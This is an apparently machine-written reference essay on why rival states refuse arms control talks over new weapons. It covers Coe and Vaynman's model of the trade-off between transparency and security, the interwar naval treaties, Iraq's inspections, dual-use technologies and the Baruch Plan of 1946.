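# Why Rival States Refuse to Negotiate over New Weapons Technologies

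## What counts as a refusal, and what might explain it

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. This definition comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who published it in 1961. It is broader than everyday usage, covering both a treaty that caps missile numbers and a telephone line meant to stop an accident from turning into a war. Since 1945 governments have proposed such cooperation for many new technologies, including atomic bombs, missiles with several warheads, weapons in space, cyber weapons and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Often one of the rivals has declined, sometimes before anyone had drafted a limit.

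These refusals are puzzling because arming is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Comparing arming with war, they argue that if two states can roughly foresee how an arms race would shift their bargaining positions, they could agree on that result at once and save the money. States seldom do so. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since the earliest identifiable one in 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Only some of these are voluntary limits between well-matched rivals on a weapon that is still new, because the count also includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states with fairly good relations.

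### Limits, safety measures and checks

Risk-reduction talks aim to prevent accidents, misreadings and unwanted escalation, whether or not they limit any weapon. Opatowski (2026) reviewed more than 100 official documents from 2015 to 2024 for *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, and found no common understanding of "risk reduction". She sorted the proposals into eight categories, which range from stockpile cuts to hotlines and research programmes. Some governments value risk reduction as protection until disarmament becomes possible. Others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, worry that it will become a substitute for disarmament. A state may therefore reject a safety measure because it wants more than the measure offers.

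A confidence-building measure is a step, usually non-binding, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of tests. These measures are needed because the same forces can be used for attack or defence, so states can misread each other's intentions. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) describes how governments tend to see a rival's build-up as a sign of aggressive intent, and how this strengthens the case for striking first in a crisis, when time is short and information is poor.

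Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement. A state can do some of this through unilateral monitoring, using its own satellites and spies to watch its rival. Cooperative monitoring needs the rival's consent because it involves inspections, declarations or sensors on the rival's territory. Some measures need hardly any verification. A hotline, for example, requires no inspections, so a government that rejects one cannot plausibly give inspections as its reason.

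### Degrees of refusal

The plainest refusal is to stay away. In 1957 the United Nations enlarged its Disarmament Commission from twelve members to twenty-five, sixteen of them allies of the United States. The Soviet Union thought the change inadequate and boycotted the commission, which left no point in meeting, according to Nogee's *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960). States may also stay away because they fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness. In *Words of War*, a study of diplomacy during wars between states, Min finds no negotiations on about 83 per cent of the days of fighting and gives this fear as a main reason. When Fidel Castro privately proposed discussions to Lyndon Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not take the message as a sign of weakness. The penalty for looking weak is presumably smaller in peacetime, but the same worry applies.

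A government can also attend talks but keep the new weapon off the agenda. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021), the United States has done this with missile defence since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. In New START, the later treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear forces, American negotiators conceded only a general mention in the preamble of the link between offensive and defensive systems.

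An offer made in order to fail is harder to recognise as a refusal. It contains what Nogee calls a "joker", a term in an otherwise attractive package that the other side cannot possibly accept. When the other side rejects the package, the proposer can accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly the ceilings on troop numbers that Western governments had been urging since 1952, but only on condition that states close their military bases abroad, which would have meant dissolving NATO. The following year American negotiators rejected the ceilings they had once favoured. Nogee cautions that some jokers may have been bargaining points and others may have reflected unresolved quarrels among officials at home. An impossible term therefore does not prove that the side that proposed it wanted the talks to fail.

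Finally, a government may take part in talks and discuss the weapon but sign nothing binding. For example, Opatowski's compendium includes a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, which does not require any state to move or give up warheads. Settling for such a declaration amounts to a refusal if a rival had proposed a binding text. Otherwise, the declaration may have been the most that anyone was asking for.

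### Six candidate explanations

**Fear of disclosure.** Inspectors who come to count one kind of missile also see the base around it. Checks thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. They derive it from a formal model of bargaining, whose predictions are easy to compare with events. States should be willing to sign if satellites and spies can check compliance well enough. If inspectors are needed, states should sign only if the inspectors would learn little else of value. A government with this fear objects to the inspection clause and accepts deals that need no inspection. If it also rejects a limit that its rival could verify by satellite, it must have some other reason.

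**Asymmetric advantage.** A state that has a lead, or expects one, may refuse a limit because it would lose more than its rival. A limit that sounds equal can still favor one side. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky proposed that the major powers all cut their troops by a third. The Soviet army was by far the largest, so in Nogee's judgement the cut would have left the Western powers permanently inferior. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of past cases from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2022), ranks a weapon's military value above every other factor in whether states want a limit.

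The wish for advantage can also lead a state to negotiate. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three purposes for which governments negotiate, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, likewise argues that the search for stability cannot by itself explain the Cold War negotiations, since both superpowers also used them to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If the wish for advantage explains refusal, a state should press for limits where its rival leads and resist them where it leads itself. It should object to the limit itself, whatever the inspection terms, and become more willing to negotiate once it loses its lead. If a leading state keeps refusing long after its rival has caught up, that is evidence against this explanation.

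Coe and Vaynman object that a government that prizes superiority should still want it at the lowest cost, and that a treaty could in principle codify it. This objection is weaker for a new technology, because the lead is often only a forecast and the two sides have no agreed ratio to put in a treaty.

**Domestic politics.** Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decay of the Cold War nuclear treaties partly on domestic politics that punish compromise. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have a case only because the rival will not accept checks strict enough to satisfy them, which makes domestic quarrels a symptom of the disclosure problem. If domestic politics is the cause, a state's position should shift with its leaders, its agencies or the balance in its legislature while the military facts stay the same. A refusal that several successive governments repeat in the same terms suggests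 another cause. The rival's politics may matter too, as Vaynman argues that political upheaval there can make an agreement more likely.

**Distrust.** Fear of cheating, the obvious reason to stay out of an agreement, explains less on its own than it seems to, because good monitoring would catch the cheating. Coe and Vaynman reason that a deal with enough monitoring needs no trust at all, so the question is why states do not accept enough monitoring. Distrust is a cause in its own right only if a state refuses even where monitoring is good. The state might expect its rival to leave the treaty openly, or to get around it with a weapon the text does not mention. Distrust was not the obstacle if a government signs a well-monitored deal with a rival it still calls a liar.

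**Talks as leverage.** A government can withhold or suspend talks to punish a rival or to win concessions on another issue. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a Russian official who wants arms control back must overcome colleagues who would rather keep it as a bargaining chip for a settlement in Ukraine. He sees a similar logic in China's use of its hotline with Washington, in which an unanswered call signals more resolve the more the Americans stress the line's importance. If leverage is the motive, the refusal should start and stop with the other dispute, and the weapon's technical features should matter little. A refusal that began before the dispute or outlasts it probably has another cause.

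**Uncertainty about an immature technology** may explain a refusal. Nobody knows early on what a new weapon will be good for, and a limit drafted in ignorance may turn out to be useless or harmful. CNAS gives the example of submarines and bombers in the early twentieth century. States wrote rules for both and at first showed restraint, but abandoned it when war revealed how hard the rules were to follow. A government with this worry can be expected to ask for studies, argue over definitions and become more willing to sign as the weapon's uses become clear. But maturity also brings deployment, and the legal scholar Sean Watts, whose criteria CNAS reviews, finds that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate. If a government says that it is too early to negotiate, and some years later that its forces cannot do without the weapon, its first argument looks like a delaying tactic.

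### Public reasons and archives

The reasons governments give for refusing are weak evidence of why they refuse. Nogee reviewed fourteen years of disarmament talks and concluded that propaganda had dominated nearly all of them. Delegates aimed many of their speeches at opinion outside the room, and they tried to reject proposals without appearing to wreck the discussions. Soviet representatives delivered much the same long, hostile speech to every United Nations body, whatever its function.

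Some motives for refusing also can't be stated publicly without defeating their purpose. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on land and air forces would have required. Coe and Vaynman cite cabinet papers that show one such motive. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had learned of the shortages, they would have doubted Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

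Misreading a state's motive for refusing can have serious consequences. Captured tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings record Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime, which the United States was then trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman count the failure to settle the matter by inspection among the causes of the 2003 war.

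Archives also have limits. Officials write memoranda to win arguments with other officials, and Soviet internal papers are much harder to obtain than American or British ones. There are almost no archives for the disputes of the past few years, so the evidence has to come from conduct: which clause a government objected to, what it accepted instead, and what had changed when it changed its position.

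### The case that refusal is sound

All six explanations assume that the rivals had something to gain from a deal, which Trachtenberg (2025) denies in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. A former Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, he argues that the United States wants stability because it wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China are arming to replace that order and so will not bargain those weapons away. He borrows a paradox from the strategist Colin Gray, that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach a treaty with Britain or France, for example, but has no use for one. Trachtenberg also argues that attempting arms control does harm, since American governments tend to delay or cancel weapons programmes while they negotiate over them, and the largest Soviet build-up of weapons for striking American forces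 came after the ABM Treaty. He does not object to keeping lines of communication open, but expects little from them. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the criticism to a century of American practice.

Egel and Vaynman answer that enemies have reached agreements in bad times as well as good, and without trusting each other. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it and the United States went on to negotiate further treaties and dealt with the violation only in 1989. In their view, each side needs to believe that the other also sees some benefit in the deal.

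This refutes the claim that such rivals cannot reach agreement, but agreement may still be unwise. A list of signed treaties cannot show who gained from them, and Vaynman's book openly assumes, without arguing, that gains exist. Part of Trachtenberg's thesis can still be tested. If opposed aims were enough to explain a refusal, a state would refuse to negotiate with its rival over any weapon. When it signs an agreement on one weapon and in the same years refuses to discuss another, the difference must lie in the weapon, how compliance would be checked, or the politics of the moment.

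## Why inspection can be more dangerous than an arms race

When rivals sign an agreement on one weapon but refuse to discuss another, the reason may be that the first is easier to monitor. Coe and Vaynman base their theory on this difference. If satellites and spies cannot monitor a weapon, a state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where to strike, whom to recruit and how weak its defences are. A government may consider that exposure more dangerous than the arms race that an agreement would prevent.

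### The bargaining model

In the theory, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either makes an offer or takes a costly action on its own to protect its position, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, help for B's domestic opponents or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and then accepts or rejects the terms. Rejection leads to conflict. After accepting, B may secretly invest in a new weapon. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt, and B can try again.

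The model needs only a few quantities:

- δ is the weight each side puts on the next period compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1. With one unit to divide per period, everything the two sides will ever divide is worth 1/(1 − δ).
- k is what one period's investment in arming costs B.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. While B stays closed, τ depends on A's own satellites and spies. It rises if B admits inspectors.
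- W is what a conflict is worth to B once B has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect if there is no deal.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning everything the two sides would otherwise lose to arming or conflict.

Without a deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B refuses inspectors because they would weaken its position in a conflict, and A would then offer it less. B is not trying to hide the arming, which A already assumes.

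In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it better terms than it could otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the better terms end. A deal without inspections is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's gain from cheating for one period, which is the chance of moving from V up to W, less the cost of trying. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. B can lose at most the whole surplus, either when the weapon appears (probability λ) or when the attempt fails and A notices (probability τ(1 − λ)). Coe and Vaynman call the lowest detection rate that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement.

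If A's satellites and spies cannot reach that rate, B has to let inspectors in, and their visits may improve A's prospects in a conflict. Call A's conflict value under inspection W<sub>A</sub>. Slightly rearranged, Coe and Vaynman's further condition is

W<sub>A</sub> + [λW + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The expression in square brackets is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal has to give B at least that much, and has to give A at least as much as A could get by attacking or counter-arming with what the inspectors had learned. If the two amounts add up to more than there is to divide, one side will break the deal. B fears inspection because of this security requirement, since B cannot rely on A's promise not to use what the inspectors learn.

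But Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always exist, no matter how large B's temptation to cheat. When they extend the model so that both states can arm, they get the same result, with the addition that there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either side.

### A worked example

The following example is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented. Let δ = 0.9, so the total value is 10, and let k = 0.1, W = 5 and V = 3. Assume also that A would tolerate B's arming if there were no deal. The surplus then equals the expected cost of B's attempts, which Coe and Vaynman give as k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)].

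| Chance that a period's arming succeeds (λ) | Surplus (S) | B's gain from one period of cheating | Detection rate A needs (τ) | Highest conflict value for A that a deal can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 8% | 6.91 |
| 15% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 35% | 6.81 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 76% | 6.71 |

When B's chance of success rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the detection rate that A needs more than quadruples. B gains more from cheating because it can arm faster, and the deal saves less because, without a deal, B would have spent fewer periods paying for its attempts.

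Even certain detection would not be enough at 25 per cent, because A can respond only in the next period, and by then B has a one in four chance of already having the weapon. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short enough for A to react before much arming has happened. That is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build. But their result that good enough monitoring can always support a deal depends on this assumption, so a technology that developed faster than governments could respond would be an exception.

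Suppose that in the 10 per cent case A's spies would notice only 2 per cent of attempts, so B must admit inspectors. Without inspection, a conflict is worth 6 to A. If inspection raises this to 6.3, the two amounts in the security requirement are 6.3 and 3.09. Their total is 9.39, which is less than 10, so a deal is still possible. If inspection raises A's conflict value to 7, the total is 10.09 and no deal is possible. Sending more inspectors would make matters worse, because A would learn even more.

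How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what is near the thing they came to inspect. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Assembly is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases, under cover of tests with ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made the same distinction, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly carried out explosives tests.

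An impartial third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying, if both trusted it to keep the rest secret. Better sensors also help by reducing the need for inspectors. But Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make agreement easier, because the extra information can harm as well as reassure.

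### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the wars

Between the world wars, the same governments limited one kind of weapon and failed to limit others, which makes the period a good test. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one soon. French officials also thought it hard to lay a keel in secret. Spies might have missed a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty was confident it would notice a large excess.

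Air and land forces were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to military ones, and conscription let an army expand quickly. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify which aircraft production was civilian. Inspectors might have been able to tell civilian from military work, and France insisted on having them. But Britain refused them because it feared exposing its depleted stocks, American officials worried about what the Japanese would learn about the Philippines' defences, and no agreement followed.

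Coe and Vaynman also considered a rival explanation, that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little sign of it in the British and American records. Each state tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

Coe and Vaynman's case is weaker on whether inspection would have worked. They cite the Allied supervision of Germany after 1919, which British and French officials thought effective. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a less encouraging account of the same inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant for arms, but they often could not, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Limits on air and land forces would thus have needed repeated surprise visits, which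 Germany had to accept after its defeat but Britain, as a victor, could refuse. The trade-off therefore looks more severe than Coe and Vaynman suggest, but it is also less certain that France would ever have been satisfied.

The naval treaties broke down in the mid-1930s, after political changes in Japan led the country to abandon them. Easy monitoring had made the treaties possible, but it could not stop a government from leaving a treaty it no longer wanted.

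### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the United States and other governments wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Because American analysts had missed so much, they were not much reassured when they found nothing. Their judgements in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons were based almost entirely on presumption.

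Only very intrusive inspections could have shown whether Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on research by Gregory Koblentz here. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved places or people connected to his security. Iraq had no weapons or active programmes left to hide after 1996, so this pattern in the years that followed is strong evidence that the regime was protecting itself.

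Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off the war would not have happened. They show that sufficient access was physically possible, since American-led investigators covered the country at modest cost after the invasion. It is less clear that access would have been enough to prevent the war. In their model, A is content to reward B for disarming, but an American government that wanted Saddam gone may have had no credible reward to offer him, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The case also differs from most refusals between rivals because Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions.

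### The figure of 40 per cent

Coe and Vaynman's third setting is the Cold War. They contrast SALT I, the 1972 missile agreement that satellites could verify, with the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which needed inspectors. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, using inflation-adjusted figures from a historical data set of national military capabilities.

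The figure measures the size of these arms races, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since it also covers weapons that nobody proposed to limit and talks that failed for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman claim only that a severe trade-off is probably common enough to account for a substantial portion of failures to control arms, since one arose at some point in all three settings. This inference is loose because they chose the settings for their variety, not at random.

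### Technologies that civilians also use

Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar governments could have avoided the aircraft and tank problem by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Compliance would have been easy to see, but the economic loss would have been enormous. Their model does not include this kind of loss.

Vaynman and Volpe examine how a technology's civilian uses affect both what inspectors must see and what else they learn. The first property they consider is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert a civilian version. A rival needs more monitoring to detect a violation when distinguishability is low. The second property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the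 technology. The more integrated it is, the more inspectors learn about matters outside the agreement. For instance, a visit to a factory making commercial drones could reveal trade secrets and the country's capacity to make military drones in wartime.

They then classified 24 technologies used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760, though a few of the histories start earlier. Some technologies changed character over time, so the classification has 29 episodes in four groups.

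| Military and civilian versions | Range of use | Episodes | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspection |
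| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Nuclear technology shows why a narrow range of use matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so outsiders need to go inside to tell which it is doing. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they worried only about nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in inspections that would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

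Tanks and military aircraft are easy to recognise, but they are kept among many other things that a state wants to hide. Governments therefore restricted where and when inspectors could go. The Korean armistice allowed them to count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the timing and location of visits.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are indistinguishable. A state must see so much to detect cheating in this zone that its rival cannot safely reveal it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only exception to the lack of agreements there, and its verification problems are so serious that they count it as evidence for their theory. American conduct supports that reading. According to an account that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States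 opposed stronger monitoring of the convention in 1991 primarily to protect its own biodefence programme, even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet biological weapons programme. Still, the convention shows that governments sometimes sign bans they cannot verify.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to separate while the rivals stayed the same. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, and the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of missile numbers in 1964. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while the larger space rockets launched from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and SALT I became possible. In space technology, the two uses became harder to separate. Craft that could repair satellites in orbit could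 wreck them just as easily, and armed forces and businesses both came to rely on space systems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed repeatedly.

Elsewhere the data are thin, with only two of the 29 episodes in the most promising group and five in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored each technology as high or low, knowing how the negotiations had ended. They count several cases as neutral, including airships and torpedoes, which victors restricted after wars. The data also combine bargains between rivals with terms imposed on defeated states and with export controls.

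Vaynman and Volpe left out components and production methods such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. This choice worked against their theory because most of these would have scored as dead-zone technologies without agreements, though states had little reason to limit them in the first place. They expect artificial intelligence as a whole to end up in the dead zone too.

### Does a lead matter on its own?

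Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed because good reconnaissance satellites had become available. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' move into silos. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that there may be a simpler explanation. The Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it there, but by the 1970s it had caught up. All three changes happened in the same few years, so these two cases are not enough to determine which mattered most.

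In the model, one side's lead should not prevent agreement, because the side that gives up more can receive better terms on something else. Cameron (2025) offers some evidence that treaties can accommodate a lead, describing the strategic arms control that emerged around the end of the Cold War as supporting Washington's military primacy. On this view, a leading state may sign because the agreement preserves its position.

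Two older cases fit the theory less well. In May 1955 the Soviet Union and the Western powers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. If so, improving the inspection terms would not have rescued the talks. The other case is a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) contrasts it with the Soviet-American nuclear rivalry because the naval race produced no arms diplomacy at all. If warships were as hard to hide then as in the 1920s, Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the two countries should have reached a deal without inspections.

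An expected lead can also enter the model through W, the value of having the weapon. In the worked example, with a 10 per cent chance of success, raising W from 5 to 7 lifts the required detection rate from 8 to 50 per cent. The rivals therefore need to agree roughly on what the weapon is worth. Coe and Vaynman assume that they do, since both sides in the model know everything except whether B is secretly investing. This is a strong assumption for a weapon still in development. One government may think modest monitoring is enough while the other expects the weapon to be decisive.

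It is also doubtful that the leading state would accept concessions on other issues if winning the race would settle those issues anyway. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about AI, where a race for a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

The hope of gaining an advantage should therefore still be treated as a separate reason states refuse to negotiate, at least until a weapon's value is clear. Governments may not want a deal even when adequate monitoring makes one possible.

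### Whose estimate of the danger counts?

An American dispute from 1984 fits Coe and Vaynman's view that domestic disagreements over arms control are about monitoring. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself.

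The same dispute also suggests a role for politics that the theory omits. The agencies considered the same bases and secrets but disagreed about how dangerous inspection would be. When that happens, a state's policy depends on which agency prevails. Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspectors before the INF Treaty partly because they decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. The model treats the severity of the trade-off as a given number, although governments have to rely on estimates made by people with their own interests.

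In her 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and describes two ways a change of leader or social unrest can lead to an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge by putting them in writing, with light monitoring. If they had instead expected to be deceived, they take a calculated risk on an agreement and protect themselves with intensive verification.

A post from Uppsala University (2026) goes further and calls domestic politics the binding constraint, because someone at home must be willing to accept the burdens of keeping an agreement. It also reports that tougher inspection does not reduce membership in arms control treaties. That finding is a weak objection to Coe and Vaynman, because a count of treaty members leaves out the treaties that inspection clauses prevented, and states that sign an intrusive treaty probably have less to lose from it.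 However, the argument that keeping an agreement depends on domestic support does fit the end of the interwar naval treaties.

### Talks with nothing to inspect

The theory explains why rivals fail to agree on limits, but it does much less to explain why they would refuse to talk. In the model, neither side loses anything by making offers or discussing terms that turn out to be unacceptable. A government that foresees no workable inspection scheme might reasonably skip a conference to avoid the trouble, but staying away would bring it no advantage. Refusals to attend must therefore be partly due to drawbacks the model leaves out, such as looking weak or giving up leverage in another dispute.

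The model applies even less to risk-reduction talks. Peczeli (2024) lists political commitments, standards of behaviour and confidence-building measures alongside binding treaties as tools of arms control. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres did not arise as part of a formal treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Such measures do not stop B from arming, so there is no secret investment to detect. Their benefit comes from avoiding accidents and misunderstandings, which the model does not include.

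Governments can still worry about disclosure in such talks. A government that warns its rival of a serious accident may have to admit that it has a certain weapon, and perhaps reveal how the weapon fails. But because it chooses what to say and when, it risks much less than it would by letting inspectors walk through a base.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend that states agree on how they will behave without limiting the weapons themselves. A rule against attacking satellites, for example, would not require anyone to look inside a spacecraft. The drawback is that the other side would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

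## The Soviet Union and international inspection, 1946 to 1955

In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States twice asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign observers. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear energy everywhere under an international agency. The Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let the two countries photograph each other from the air. Soviet leaders refused both. They were behind the United States in atomic bombs in 1946 and in the bombers to carry them in 1955. Comparing the two refusals helps to separate the fear of disclosure from the wish to catch up, because the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, while Open Skies would not have limited any weapon.

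### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

American officials had a reason to want limits on atomic weapons while they were ahead. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, advised that the United States and Britain could expect to stay ahead for at most three or four years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They argued that after that, only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could provide security. Their thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and became the basis of the American plan.

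Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that this would make inspection easier, because if nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the existence of one would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

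The Authority would have had to survey the world's uranium and thorium continuously, and its staff would have had to enter and leave countries freely. For the Soviet Union, this would have meant foreign geologists prospecting across its territory and foreign managers in its nuclear plants.

Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violations. He estimated that a state could have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment in the UN Security Council. The United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its full knowledge. He gave no dates for the stages in between.

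Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His proposal, published in the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy all existing ones within three months, when only the United States had any. The Security Council would have dealt with violations, and its permanent members would have kept their veto. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from that July in Papers Past, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

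Each proposal protected the country that made it during the transition to disarmament. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then found a reason to keep them, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than when it started. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

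### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position on inspection shifted that autumn, as Soviet documents described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) show. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that it was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, since the Americans were attacking it for not addressing inspection. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspectors for arms reductions should be separate from those for atomic energy, because only the atomic energy inspectors would be permanent.

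Stalin did not object to what the inspectors might learn. He may not have worried about it, or he may have expected that no inspectors would ever come. Holloway leans towards the second explanation. He thinks the leadership wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, whether or not an agreement was possible or desirable.

By the end of 1946, the two sides seemed closer. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. On 30 December the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But in the same meeting Gromyko again demanded an early ban on atomic weapons, while the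 commission's report made the ban part of a full control treaty. The two sides still disagreed as much as they had in June about whether the ban or the controls should come first.

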